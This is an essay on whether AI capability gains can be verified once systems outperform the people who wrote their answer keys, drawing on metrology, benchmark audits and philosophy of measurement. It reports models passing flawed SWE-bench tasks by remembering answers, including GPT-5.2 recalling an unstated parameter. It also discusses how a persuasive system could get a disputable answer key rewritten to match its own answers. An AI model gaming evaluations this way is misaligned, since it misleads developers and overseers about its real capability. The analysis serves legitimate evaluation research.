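# Can gains in AI capability be verified once no outside standard is better than the system being measured?

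## What makes a measurement trustworthy, and where does the chain of standards end?

Metrology is the science of measurement. Metrologists maintain the units, build the standards that embody them, and work out how far to trust a reading. The best instrument of each kind has always given them trouble, because people use it to check all the others but have nothing better to check it against.

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem. They usually test a system by comparing its answers with reference answers that people made. As long as those people are better at the task than the system, a higher score is decent evidence of a capability gain, an increase in what the system can do. Once the system is better than they are, it is unclear what a higher score shows. Whether anyone can verify a gain at that point depends on what a reference does for a measurement, which metrologists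 have worked out in some detail for quantities such as mass.

Their shared dictionary is the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM, 2012). Eight international organisations maintain it through the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM).

### From a kitchen scale to the kilogram

A cook tips flour onto a kitchen scale and reads 500 g. The measurand, which JCGM defines as the "quantity intended to be measured", is the mass of the flour, but the scale responds to the force of the flour on the plate. Such a difference hardly matters in a kitchen, but it matters more in one of JCGM's own examples, a steel rod whose length somebody wants to know at 20 °C. In a workshop at 23 °C the rod is longer, so even a perfect reading taken there would need to be corrected to give the length at 20 °C.

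How does the cook know that "500" on the display means 500 g? Calibration supplies the link, and JCGM splits it into two steps. Someone first puts weights of known mass on the scale and records how the readings relate to the known values, with the uncertainties of both. They then use that relation to turn later readings into results. If a 500 g weight shows as 502 g and a 1 kg weight as 1,004 g, a display of 500 g means about 498 g of flour. (Machine-learning researchers use "calibration" for something else, the match between a system's stated confidence and its accuracy.)

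The weights need values too, and *Metrology in Short* (Morley and Trumpfheller, 2024) describes where they come from. The maker of the scale keeps working standards, which are weights for routine checks, and periodically sends them to a calibration laboratory. The laboratory compares them with its reference standards, which it checks against the national standard. A single institute in each country holds the national standard for a given unit. That standard gets its value by comparison with the international standards of the SI, the International System of Units. Only a handful of laboratories hold those international standards, and the only thing above them in the chain is the definition of the kilogram.

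Under JCGM's definition, a measurement result has metrological traceability when it can be related to a stated reference through an unbroken, documented chain of calibrations, each of which adds to the uncertainty. *Metrological Timelines in Traceability* (Ehrlich and Rasberry, 1998) points out that traceability belongs to the result, not to the scale or the laboratory, because each result has an uncertainty that depends on the circumstances at the time. A scale with a valid calibration certificate can give an untraceable reading if it has been dropped since it was calibrated. JCGM also cautions that traceability does not guarantee that the uncertainty is small enough for the purpose or that no mistakes were made. The definition also does not specify where the chain must end, as the trade magazine Quality Digest has noted.

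### How the uncertainties combine

Measurement uncertainty is a stated range around the result within which the true value plausibly lies. *The Critical Role of International Comparisons in Global Metrology System* (Salzenstein, Wu and Pavlyuchenko, 2025) states that a result without an uncertainty has no meaning. Metrologists usually express each source of error as a standard uncertainty, which is a standard deviation. These figures come either from statistics on repeated readings ("Type A") or from certificates, manufacturers' specifications, known drift or experience ("Type B"). An uncertainty budget lists the known sources of error, the size of each and their combined effect.

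Take a chain of three calibrations, from the national standard down to the scale, with standard uncertainties of 1, 3 and 10 units. If the errors at the three steps are independent, their variances add, and the combined standard uncertainty is the root of the sum of squares:

√(1² + 3² + 10²) = √110 ≈ 10.5

The bottom step contributes 100 of the 110, or 91% of the variance, so our cook has very little to gain from a better national kilogram. Making the top step perfect would reduce the total uncertainty only from 10.49 to 10.44, while halving the uncertainty of the bottom step would reduce it to 5.9.

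This sum holds only for independent errors. If one cause pushed all three steps in the same direction, the errors would simply add up to 14 units. JCGM therefore says an uncertainty budget should include covariances, which measure how much errors vary together.

The same arithmetic explains why a calibrating reference is normally several times more accurate than the instrument under test. If the instrument has an uncertainty of 1, a reference with an uncertainty of one third brings the total to 1.05, and one with an uncertainty of one quarter brings it to 1.03. In both cases the reference adds so little that any sizeable discrepancy comes from the instrument. If the reference is no better than the instrument, the total is 1.41, and when the two disagree nobody can tell which is wrong. If the reference is three times worse, the total is 3.2, and the comparison mostly tests the reference.

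JCGM's entry on measurement standards notes that the standard's share of the total uncertainty is often small, but gives no fixed ratio. The accuracy classes used for weights are more definite, since each sets a limit on how far a weight may depart from its nominal mass. For a 1 kg weight, the limits in the three best classes are 0.5, 1.6 and 5 mg, according to the laboratory supplier ProSciTech. For a five-tonne weight, the three tightest limits in the international table from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML, 2004) are 25, 80 and 250 g. In both cases, each limit is about a third of the next.

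### Where the chain ends

A chain of standards, each calibrated against a better one, has to end somewhere. It ends at a primary standard, whose value metrologists establish without calibrating it against another standard of the same quantity. JCGM's entry on primary standards allows two ways of obtaining one.

The first is to work from other quantities. A laboratory can build a pressure standard from separate measurements of force and area, without using a pressure gauge. JCGM gives a simpler example. To find how much water a 50 ml pipette delivers, a chemist weighs a beaker before and after adding the water, then converts the difference to a volume using the density of water at that temperature. This procedure needs standards of mass and temperature but not of volume, and for traceability each of those inputs needs its own chain. The chain for volume therefore branches into chains for other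 quantities rather than quite ending, and any error in the volume must come from something other than a faulty volume standard.

The other way is convention, where people agree that a chosen object is the standard. Until 2019, the kilogram was defined this way, by a metal cylinder. Morley and Trumpfheller describe a paradox in this definition. If a 10 g piece had broken off, the cylinder would really have weighed 990 g but officially still have weighed exactly one kilogram.

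The paradox arises because a single object served as both definition and realization. A definition fixes what a unit is. A realization is an experiment or device that produces the unit in practice, always with some error. Where the two are separate, even the best standards come with an uncertainty. JCGM gives the example of a caesium frequency standard with a relative standard uncertainty of 2 parts in 10¹⁵. A laboratory at the top of the chain has no better standard of the same kind to compare its own against, so it has to determine the uncertainty some other way.

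### An answer key as a chain of calibrations

AI benchmarks typically pair each input with a desired output. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a 2025 review, notes that people are always involved in creating these reference answers. We can compare the flour example with a hypothetical test made of 1,000 chest X-rays labeled by radiologists.

| | Weighing flour | Scoring an AI system on X-rays |
|---|---|---|
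| Result | Reading on the display | Share of answers that match the answer key |
| Immediate reference | Working weights | Answer key |
| Where that comes from | Reference and national standards | Radiologists who labelled the images |
| Further up | International standards | The radiologists' training, or consensus among colleagues |
| Top | Definition of the kilogram | Usually undocumented |

The two chains have the same structure, but the one in the right column lacks most of the documentation that makes a chain of comparisons a traceable result.

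The first gap is that the answer key has no stated uncertainty. Suppose the system matches the key on 900 of the 1,000 images. The standard uncertainty from sampling is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1000), or just under one percentage point, which a developer can calculate from the score alone. This accounts for the chance selection of test images but not for the radiologists' mistakes. If the labels contributed another 3 percentage points of uncertainty, independently of the sampling, the total would be about 3.1 points, more than three times what the developer would have reported. Running the test again would not expose the problem. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes the general point that repetition can reduce random error but not systematic bias.

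*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that the omission is common. It describes AI evaluation as having "little in the way of metrology" and compares the field to a wild west of results that nobody can compare. The paper argues for a new theory of measurement, so it may overstate the problem. *Reality Check* (2025), which also argues for a different approach to evaluation, points to metrology as the foundation for estimates of uncertainty that include systematic as well as random error.

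A calibration certificate for a weight leads to the next standard up, but no document links a particular radiologist's label to the medical schools, textbooks and other radiologists that shaped the judgement behind it. ISO 33406:2024 is a standard for laboratory reference materials. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025) summarises its advice that, where a label rests on comparison with reference data or with another reference material, the documentation should state which. Benchmark developers could already follow this advice.

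Metrologists have also been slow to deal with nominal properties, which are categories with no size, such as a diagnosis. JCGM's entry on measurement excludes them. A test score qualifies because it is a count, but the labels being counted do not. The framework paper calls the coverage of nominal variables in VIM, and in the companion guide on uncertainty, "negligible". ISO/IEC's draft of a fourth edition of VIM, which went out for a vote from April to July 2026, adds a chapter on nominal properties, with entries for standards, calibration, uncertainty and traceability. Much of the chapter comes from the vocabulary of clinical laboratories. IUPAC, the international union of chemists, already has a term for the top of such a chain. It defines a "primary reference examination procedure" as one that assigns a category without relying on any existing standard for categories of that kind. It is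 much harder to say what would count as such a procedure for an essay, a legal opinion or a research plan.

### More accurate, more stable or independent?

Suppose a developer fully documented the chain of standards, and the system then became better than the radiologists. The reference at the end of the chain would be worse than the system under test. Whether that invalidates the measurement depends on what the reference was for, and "a better reference" can refer to several properties, some of which a reference can have without the others.

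A reference may need to be more accurate than the system it checks, that is, closer to the truth. In this textbook case, a single comparison shows which of the two is wrong. But if verification always requires greater accuracy, nobody can verify a system that is better than every available reference. Nobody could verify a primary standard either, and metrologists would have much less reason to trust their best clocks than most people suppose.

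Perhaps it is enough for the reference to be more stable. A bathroom scale that always reads 2 kg too high will still register a loss of 3 kg correctly. Ehrlich and Rasberry describe how a national institute uses this to monitor a primary standard. The institute repeatedly calibrates a set of control standards with the primary standard and plots the results over time. The control standards do not have to be fit to serve as primary standards, only steady and repeatable enough for a change in the primary standard to show up on the chart. This method will catch drift but miss an error present from the start. An answer key is about as stable as a reference can be, since nobody need ever edit the file. But wherever the key is wrong, a system can get closer to the truth while agreeing less with the key.

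The remaining candidate is independence, meaning that the reference's errors and the system's errors have different causes. The cook could check the scale with a litre of water from a measuring jug. The jug is the cruder instrument, but a failing battery in the scale would not affect it, so agreement between the two is some evidence that the scale is right. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends using different instruments or physical principles for this reason. Ehrlich and Rasberry want control standards that differ in design from each other and from the primary standard, so that their changes over time are less likely to be correlated. Independence may be the hardest property to secure for AI. Language models learn largely from text that people wrote, and people also write the answer keys, so a common misconception can easily appear in both. The system's answer would then match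 the key even though both were wrong, which metrologists would treat as a shared error.

In ordinary calibration, the standard has all of these properties. A good reference weight is more accurate and more stable than the kitchen scale it checks, and its errors are unrelated to the scale's electronics. Once a system has overtaken the people who labelled its test, the answer key is no longer more accurate than the system. The key is still stable, but it may never have been independent. The definitions alone do not determine whether stability or independence can support a verified gain without superior accuracy, or how much of either would be needed.

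## What happens to a score when the system is better than its answer key?

A system that is better than the people who wrote its test will sometimes lose marks for right answers because the key is wrong. How much this distorts the score depends mostly on whether the system and the key tend to be wrong on the same questions.

### When the errors are unrelated

Take a test made of yes/no questions. Let a be the system's true accuracy, the share of its answers that are in fact correct, and let e be the share of questions on which the key is wrong. If the system's errors have nothing to do with the key's, both are right on a(1 − e) of the questions, and the answers match. Both are wrong on (1 − a)e of them, and those answers match too, because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. The score s is the sum:

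s = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

Suppose the key is wrong on 5% of the questions. A perfect system scores 95%. A system with a true accuracy of 97% scores 92.3%, and an improved version at 99% scores 94.1%. The key multiplies every gain by 1 − 2e, where e is the key's error rate, so a real improvement of 2 points appears as 1.8. Although both versions are more accurate than the key, the developer can still see which is better.

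Recovering the true accuracy is harder, because the developer has to know e. If they believed the key was wrong on 4% of questions when it was actually wrong on 5%, they would calculate a true accuracy of 96% from the score of 92.3%, which is one point too low. But they would estimate the gain at 1.96 points, which is almost exactly right.

The faulty key does make the gain harder to tell from chance. Suppose each version answers its own random sample of 1,000 questions. With a flawless key, the gain would be 3.2 times the standard uncertainty of the difference between the two scores. With 5% of the key's answers wrong, it would be only 1.6 times, and the developer would need about four times as many questions to bring it back to 3.2.

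On open-ended questions, two wrong answers rarely coincide. The score is then roughly a(1 − e), and a perfect system scores 1 − e.

### When the system shares the key's mistakes

A system that had learned the annotators' mistakes along with their knowledge would match the key on every question. It would score 100%, five points more than the perfect system, even though its true accuracy would be 95%.

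Most systems will fall somewhere between these extremes, so it helps to split accuracy in two. Let a₁ be the system's accuracy where the key is right, and a₂ its accuracy where the key is wrong. On yes/no questions:

true accuracy = (1 − e)a₁ + e·a₂

score = (1 − e)a₁ + e(1 − a₂)

Any improvement in a₂ raises the true accuracy and lowers the score by the same amount. The table shows four hypothetical systems, again scored against a key that is wrong on 5% of questions.

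| System | Accuracy where the key is right | Accuracy where the key is wrong | True accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Copy of the annotators | 100% | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| Older system | 98% | 20% | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| Newer system | 98% | 90% | 97.6% | 93.6% |

The newer system is 3.5 points more accurate than the older one but scores 3.5 points lower. Knowing e would not help here, because the score alone is not enough to separate a₁ from a₂. To do that, somebody has to find the questions on which the key is wrong.

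### How often real keys are wrong

Researchers have been checking answer keys for errors for some years. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues showed in 2021 that label errors in common test sets can affect which model looks best, and MMLU-Redux later documented errors in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) mentions an audit of a test in which systems turn questions into database queries. Correcting the questions and reference queries changed the ranking of the methods.

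Some of the hardest recent tests have very unreliable answer keys. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions, designed so that the leading models of the time would fail. In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, used one of its agents and a group of experts to audit the 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%, while the rest depended on interpretation. Scale AI, which helped build the exam, ran its own check and arrived at 18% rather than 30%.

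Haste partly explains why a test written by experts has so many errors. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full. Ríos points to the rule for selecting questions, and a simple example shows how such a rule can raise the share of wrong answers. Suppose authors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answers, and the organisers keep only those on which a strong model's answer differs from the author's. If the model can solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, 190 of them remain. Nearly all of the 50 faulty ones remain too, because the model is unlikely to make the same mistake as the author. The share of wrong answers rises from 5% to about 21%, and a better model would raise it further by solving more of the sound questions.

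A larger audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered the whole exam. It combined outside experts, repeated attempts by leading models and a final decision by the team's own reviewers. The team passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the written explanation, which does not affect scores, so these figures do not show that three quarters of the answers were wrong.

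Some corrections are debatable. One question was about a technique in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The task was to give the share of words the target would accept if the two were the same model. The original answer was slightly less than all, because graphics chips produce small numerical differences. The auditors changed it to all, which is correct in theory, though an engineer could defend the original.

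Correcting the key raised the models' scores by 7 to 10 points on average. On text-only items where the auditors had changed the question or the answer, the gain was 30 to 40 points. The seven models with published figures kept the same order on the full set, apart from one broken tie. On the revised items, GPT-5.2 moved from third to first. Some of the gain may be an artefact, because the auditors had used models' answers as evidence. If the human reviewers relied on those answers, the new key will match models' answers more often than it should.

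Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that by November 2026 the model had scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with access to tools. If the original key were wrong on 18% of the whole exam, a perfect system would score about 82% against it. If FutureHouse's 29% held for every subject, which nobody has shown, the ceiling would be 71% and Fable 5.2 would already be above it.

FrontierMath had similar trouble. Mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems, which range from undergraduate to research level. In May 2026 Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, together 42% of the original 350. If every error had made the recorded answer wrong, a flawless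 mathematician would have scored about 58%. Digital Applied (2026) reports that all scores rose on the new version and the rankings stayed similar. This is roughly what the formula for unrelated errors predicts.

### Scores above the ceiling

Coding tests offer the clearest sign of systems matching the defects in an answer key. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from open-source software projects, and the answer key for each is a set of automated tests that a fix must pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In one, the tests call a function named `get_annotation`, but the task description does not mention that name, so a working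 fix that used a different name would fail.

Those 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. A programmer who did exactly what the descriptions asked, and failed only those 82, would score about 84%. In the six months before the audit, the best score had risen slowly from 74.9% to 80.9%, as one might expect near a ceiling. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0%, according to the website Agentpedia. That score means it failed only 25 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 flawed ones.

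Some of the 82 were extremely difficult rather than impossible, and a good programmer can sometimes guess an unstated convention. But OpenAI had already seen that a model can also pass by remembering the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software. It had probably seen the material in training. A higher score on such tasks is evidence that a model remembers the answer key better, but it is weak evidence that the model has become a better programmer.

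OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that test too, and in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* it estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation. Many of the tests reject correct work, but the engineers also judged that 9.4% of the tasks had tests too thin to reliably catch an incomplete fix.

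How auditors choose what to examine limits what they find. In the SWE-bench Verified audit, OpenAI examined tasks that a model had trouble solving and did not examine the other 362. That is a sensible use of engineers' time, but it mostly finds errors in the key that lower the system's score. When the system makes the same error as the key, its answer is marked correct, and nobody has a reason to check it.

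### Letting the system dispute the key

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal procedure for handling disagreements with the answer key, called audit-then-score, and applies it to claims in long research reports written by AI. When a system's verdict on a claim differs from the key's, the system must submit evidence and a written argument. An auditor compares these with the reasons on file for the existing verdict and changes the key if the new case is stronger. The system is scored only after this review.

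To test whether experts could write a reliable key, Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in their own fields. Among these they hid 143 claims with known answers, including 120 in which they had planted an error. Planting errors provides a reference without superior expertise, because whoever plants an error knows it is there. Working alone, the experts judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. When they then audited the verdicts of three successively stronger AI agents, the experts' accuracy rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and 90.9%. Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* attributes the improvement to the change in task, since an auditor compares two concrete cases, while someone working from scratch also has to find the evidence.

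That is a large improvement, but most of the hidden claims were false, so an expert who rejected every one would have been correct about 84% of the time. The unaided experts were evidently too trusting, and the agents may have helped partly by making them more suspicious.

A wrong agent overturned an expert's correct judgement about one time in six. On 13.3% of the hidden claims, the expert was right and held firm against a wrong agent, and on 2.8% the expert was right but gave way. When the agent was right and the expert was mistaken, the agent corrected the expert four times in five. Both were wrong at the start on another 11.2% of claims, and the experts did not correct any of them.

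At those rates the procedure should improve even a fairly good key. Suppose a key to a set of yes/no questions is wrong on 5% of them, and the system has a true accuracy of 97%, with errors unrelated to the key's. The system would rightly dispute 4.85% of the key's answers and wrongly dispute 2.85%. If auditors accepted four fifths of the correct disputes and a sixth of the mistaken ones, the key's error rate would fall from 5% to about 1.6%.

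A more persuasive system could spoil this. If the auditor accepted every dispute, the key would become a copy of the system's answers, and the system would score 100% whatever its true accuracy. A system that was 90% accurate would then have replaced a key that was wrong on 5% of questions with one that was wrong on 10%. The agents in the study had no special training in winning disputes, but a developer who trained a system on its score under this procedure would be rewarding it for winning them.

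As safeguards, Huang and colleagues plan to keep old versions of the key and a log of changes, check its accuracy on the hidden claims periodically, and schedule a fresh expert audit once changes affect more than 5% of the verdicts. They also tried accepting a change only when a human and an AI auditor agreed. Accuracy rose from 86% to 88% in one round and fell from 90.9% to 90.2% in the next. The hidden claims are the most valuable check because their answers are not open to dispute, so a system cannot get them changed by arguing. But these claims only cover errors that the researchers knew how to plant. The researchers also plan to have AI auditors handle most future disputes, which makes shared errors more likely.

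### Tests that count parity with a human

A logo or an architectural drawing has no single right answer to put in a key. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a finished piece of human work as the reference. The benchmark consists of 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers, and each includes the original instructions, the input files and the work the professional delivered. The median project took a person 11.5 hours.

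Human evaluators compare the AI system's work with the freelancer's and give it one of three grades. The lowest is for work that a reasonable client would not accept, the middle is for work that meets the brief as well as the freelancer's did, and the top is for work that is better overall. The main result, the automation rate, is the share of projects that receive the middle or top grade.

In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, as 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026), and in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Not all of this rise came from the models. The July tests used a new set-up in which a separate agent criticised the work and sent it back for revision, and Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others.

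Current systems still fall well short of the human standard. In another test against such a standard, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group sets for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). As long as systems fail on most projects and the set-up stays the same, a rising automation rate is good evidence of a capability gain.

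The trouble starts later, as scores approach 100%. Suppose, for illustration, that the quality gap between the system's work and the freelancer's follows a bell curve across projects, and that better systems shift the whole curve upward. Going from 2.5% to 41.3% then takes a shift of 1.74 standard deviations. A second shift of the same size would raise the rate to about 94%, and a third to 99.9%. On the 230 projects that the index keeps private for scoring, the third would probably look like a perfect result, and a fourth would not show up. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, makes the general point that two systems scoring 99% may differ in ability if the test cannot separate high performers.

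A parity score therefore cannot show how much better a system is than the human freelancer. Reporting the top grade separately would help a little, but work slightly better than the freelancer's would still get the same grade as work that is far better. Mazeika and colleagues also rate systems by comparing their work directly with each other's, on a scale that continues past the human level. This removes the ceiling set by the freelancer's work, but evaluators still have to recognise which of two pieces is better when both are beyond what the freelancer could do.

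## How is a top standard validated when nothing stands above it?

Metrologists cannot check a primary standard against a better one, so they compare it with others of about the same quality. These comparisons could miss an error that all the standards share. Machinists have a simple method that shows when comparison among equals is enough.

### Three plates and no master plate

A machinist can make a flat metal plate without a flat one to copy. They coat one plate with a thin layer of coloured paste, lay a second on top, and scrape away the spots where the colour transfers. After many rounds the two plates fit, but they may both be curved, one a shallow dome and the other a matching hollow. Correcting this requires a third plate. According to *The testing of plane surfaces*, machinists have no other method of making a flat plate from scratch than to work three plates until they all fit one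 another.

Let a, b and c be the height of the bulge in the middle of each plate, positive for a dome and negative for a hollow. Two plates fit when their bulges cancel, so three fits give three equations:

a + b = 0, b + c = 0, c + a = 0

The first two equations give a = −b and c = −b, so a = c. The third gives a + c = 0, so a and c are both zero. Then b is zero too, which means all three plates must be flat.

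The plates do not even have to fit together. Suppose the bulges add up to 3 micrometres for A and B, 5 for B and C, and 4 for C and A. These sums total 12 and count each plate twice, so the three bulges total 6. Subtracting each pair's sum from 6 gives the bulge of the remaining plate, which is 1 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C. The machinist knows the error of every plate, though none is flat. *Self-Calibration*, by Evans, Hocken and Estler, surveys many such techniques for measuring accurately without a calibrated reference. Physicists do a related calculation with three clocks.

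The method works because one plate lies face down on the other, so their errors add. If all three plates had the same 2-micrometre dome, every pair would show a mismatch of 4 micrometres. A balance instead shows the difference between two masses, so shared errors cancel. If three 1 kg weights are all 2 mg too heavy, the balance reads zero for every pair, and adding more weights with the same fault would not reveal it. Most comparisons between standards are more like the balance than the plates.

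Three plates can fit together in every pairing without being flat, because they can have shapes that a single number for the bulge doesn't capture. *Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces* describes three plates twisted into the same saddle, with two opposite corners high and the other two low. Turning a plate face down swaps its left and right, so its low corners meet the other plate's high ones, and every pair fits perfectly. To catch this, the machinist turns one plate 90° and tries again, which makes the high corners collide.

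A quarter turn also misses some errors, because an error stays hidden if it cancels in every comparison made. A ripple with four high points and four low points around the edge looks the same after a 90° turn and shows up only at 45°. Ai and Wyant (2016), in *Absolute testing of flats decomposed to even and odd functions*, measured three optical flats in eight orientations, including turns of 180°, 90° and 45°, and still found the twisted part of the shape the hardest to recover.

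### Thermometers with no thermometer to check them

For flatness, geometry supplies a definition and the rule that bulges add. Early makers of thermometers had no such help. They filled glass tubes with a liquid, marked 0 at the freezing point of water and 100 at the boiling point, and divided the space between evenly. Tubes with different liquids then gave different readings in the same bath, as course notes from NYU show with figures from the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang:

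| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Deciding which thermometer liquid is right raises what Chang, in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), calls the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "to do with laws"). Nobody can see a temperature, so people read the height of a liquid column and rely on a law that links height to temperature. To test that law, they would have to compare heights with known temperatures, which would require a thermometer they already trusted.

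One solution is to pick a thermometer liquid and declare it correct by convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* objects that this makes the choice arbitrary and permanent, whereas scientists have chosen standards for empirical reasons and later replaced them with ones they judged more accurate.

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without already knowing the temperature. He required thermometers of one type to agree with each other when he varied how they were built. As Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) explains, one situation cannot have several temperatures just because the instruments differ. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures. Air thermometers still agreed when Regnault changed the density of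 the air inside, so he preferred them.

Regnault's test could rule out a type of thermometer but could not prove one right. If air expanded unevenly, so that every air thermometer read 52° when the temperature was 50°, they would still agree. The NYU notes point out that Regnault never showed that air expands in proportion to temperature, and that his comparisons went only to about 340 °C. He could also always have varied another feature of the design. Mapping Ignorance describes the decision to stop testing as a matter of trained judgement.

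Chang calls the longer process epistemic iteration. People start from an imperfect standard, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, retells how this began with temperature. People first judged heat by touch, then noticed that fluids expand roughly in step with how hot things feel. They used this to build thermoscopes, which show that one thing is hotter than another without giving a number. A cave feels warmer in winter than in summer, but a thermoscope shows the opposite. People trusted the thermoscope over touch, even though they had first trusted it because it mostly agreed with touch.

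People had good grounds for trusting the thermoscope over touch. Lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has just been in hot water and warm to a hand that has been in cold, so touch fails Regnault's test badly. A thermoscope gives much the same result whoever uses it. A new instrument can therefore be better than the standard first used to validate it, and people can have reasons to believe this without a third instrument better than both.

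The philosopher Bas van Fraassen calls the general task coordination, which means linking a quantity in a theory to a procedure that measures it. Before anyone had built a thermometer, he points out, there was none to settle which procedure measured temperature. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his view, scientists cannot settle what temperature is before deciding what counts as measuring it, or the reverse, so they refine both answers together. Van Fraassen describes this process both "from above", where a physicist with modern theory can calculate the errors in Regnault's air thermometers, and "from within", where Regnault had only the instruments and theories of the 1840s. The circular dependence between defining temperature and measuring it seems to be a fatal problem only for someone who insists on starting without assumptions.

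Whoever maintains today's best standard has no better one to check it against. Chang thinks progress in measurement means a more coherent system of theory and instruments. He concludes that it cannot mean getting closer to the truth, because nobody has independent access to the truth to check this. Isaac rejects that conclusion for reasons that depend on how different the instruments are from one another.

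### What a key comparison tests

Another philosopher of science, Eran Tal, studied how metrologists judge modern standards. The length of a second is defined by a caesium atom at absolute zero, which no laboratory can reach, so no real clock matches the definition exactly. In *How Accurate Is the Standard Second?* (2022), Tal argues that metrologists assess real clocks by comparing them with each other, using a model of how each clock differs from the ideal, for example because its atoms are warmer than absolute zero. They use the model to calculate a correction and estimate the uncertainty that remains.

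Jalloh (2024), in *Calibrating The Theory of Model Mediated Measurement*, sets out Tal's three conditions for successfully calibrating one measurement procedure against another. The models of the two procedures must treat them as measuring the same quantity. Metrologists must correct each result for the systematic errors in its model. The corrected results must agree within the limits that the models set. Tal holds that nobody can establish any one of these conditions without relying on the other two. If two clocks disagree, for instance, a correction may be missing, or the clocks may be measuring slightly different things.

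Suppose two realizations differ by 5 units after correction. If their standard uncertainties are 3 and 4, the uncertainty of the difference is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so a gap of 5 is unsurprising. If both laboratories claimed an uncertainty of 1, the uncertainty of the difference would be only 1.4. The gap would be 3.5 times as large, and at least one laboratory's model would probably have left something out. The comparison therefore tests the uncertainty budgets as well as the values. Agreement is stronger evidence when the claimed uncertainties are small, because a laboratory could always pass by claiming a very large one, though its standard would then be of little use.

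National laboratories run this test as a key comparison. An international committee of specialists chooses a comparison that tests the main techniques in a field, and a pilot laboratory organises it. Typically, an object travels between laboratories, and each one measures it with its own standard and reports a value with an uncertainty. Repeat measurements before and after the trip show whether the object changed on the way. The organisers usually combine the results into a reference value and publish how far each laboratory's value is from it, with the uncertainty of that deviation. Metrologists call this pair of numbers a degree of equivalence. *CIPM MRA-G-11 v1.2* (Possolo, 2021) explains proposed changes to the international guidelines for these comparisons.

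For example, suppose four laboratories measure a travelling 1 kg weight and find it 10, 16, 22 and 60 micrograms heavier than its nominal mass, each with an uncertainty of 10 micrograms. The mean is 27, so the fourth laboratory deviates by 33. But its own result raises the mean. Without it, the mean is 16 and the deviation is 44. Possolo recommends leaving each laboratory out in turn as a check on the reference value.

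Sometimes the results scatter more than the stated uncertainties can explain. Statisticians call the unexplained part dark uncertainty, and under the proposed guidelines the organisers would account for it. They would also need a substantive reason, such as a known fault in the apparatus, to exclude a laboratory's result from the reference value, and being a statistical outlier would not be enough. This is wise, because the outlier may be the only laboratory that has avoided a common mistake.

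### When the results agree and are wrong

Suppose all four laboratories used the same faulty correction, perhaps for the buoyancy of air, which made every result 20 micrograms too high. The reference value would also rise by 20 micrograms, so none of the published deviations would change. Key comparisons have the same weakness as the balance, because each deviation is a difference between results. Agreement within uncertainties is evidence against errors that vary between laboratories, but not against an error they all share.

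Jalloh extends the objection to instruments that go beyond the range of their predecessors. A new pressure gauge may agree with the old ones wherever both work but go wrong at higher pressures, where no older gauge can be used to check it. Jalloh proposes dimensional analysis as a check that does not depend on detailed models of the gauges. The two sides of a physical equation must have the same dimensions, so a mass can never equal a force. He argues that the physicist Percy Bridgman used this kind of reasoning to find a systematic error in high-pressure experiments. The check is weak on its own, because a pressure that is wrong by a factor of two still has the dimensions of a pressure.

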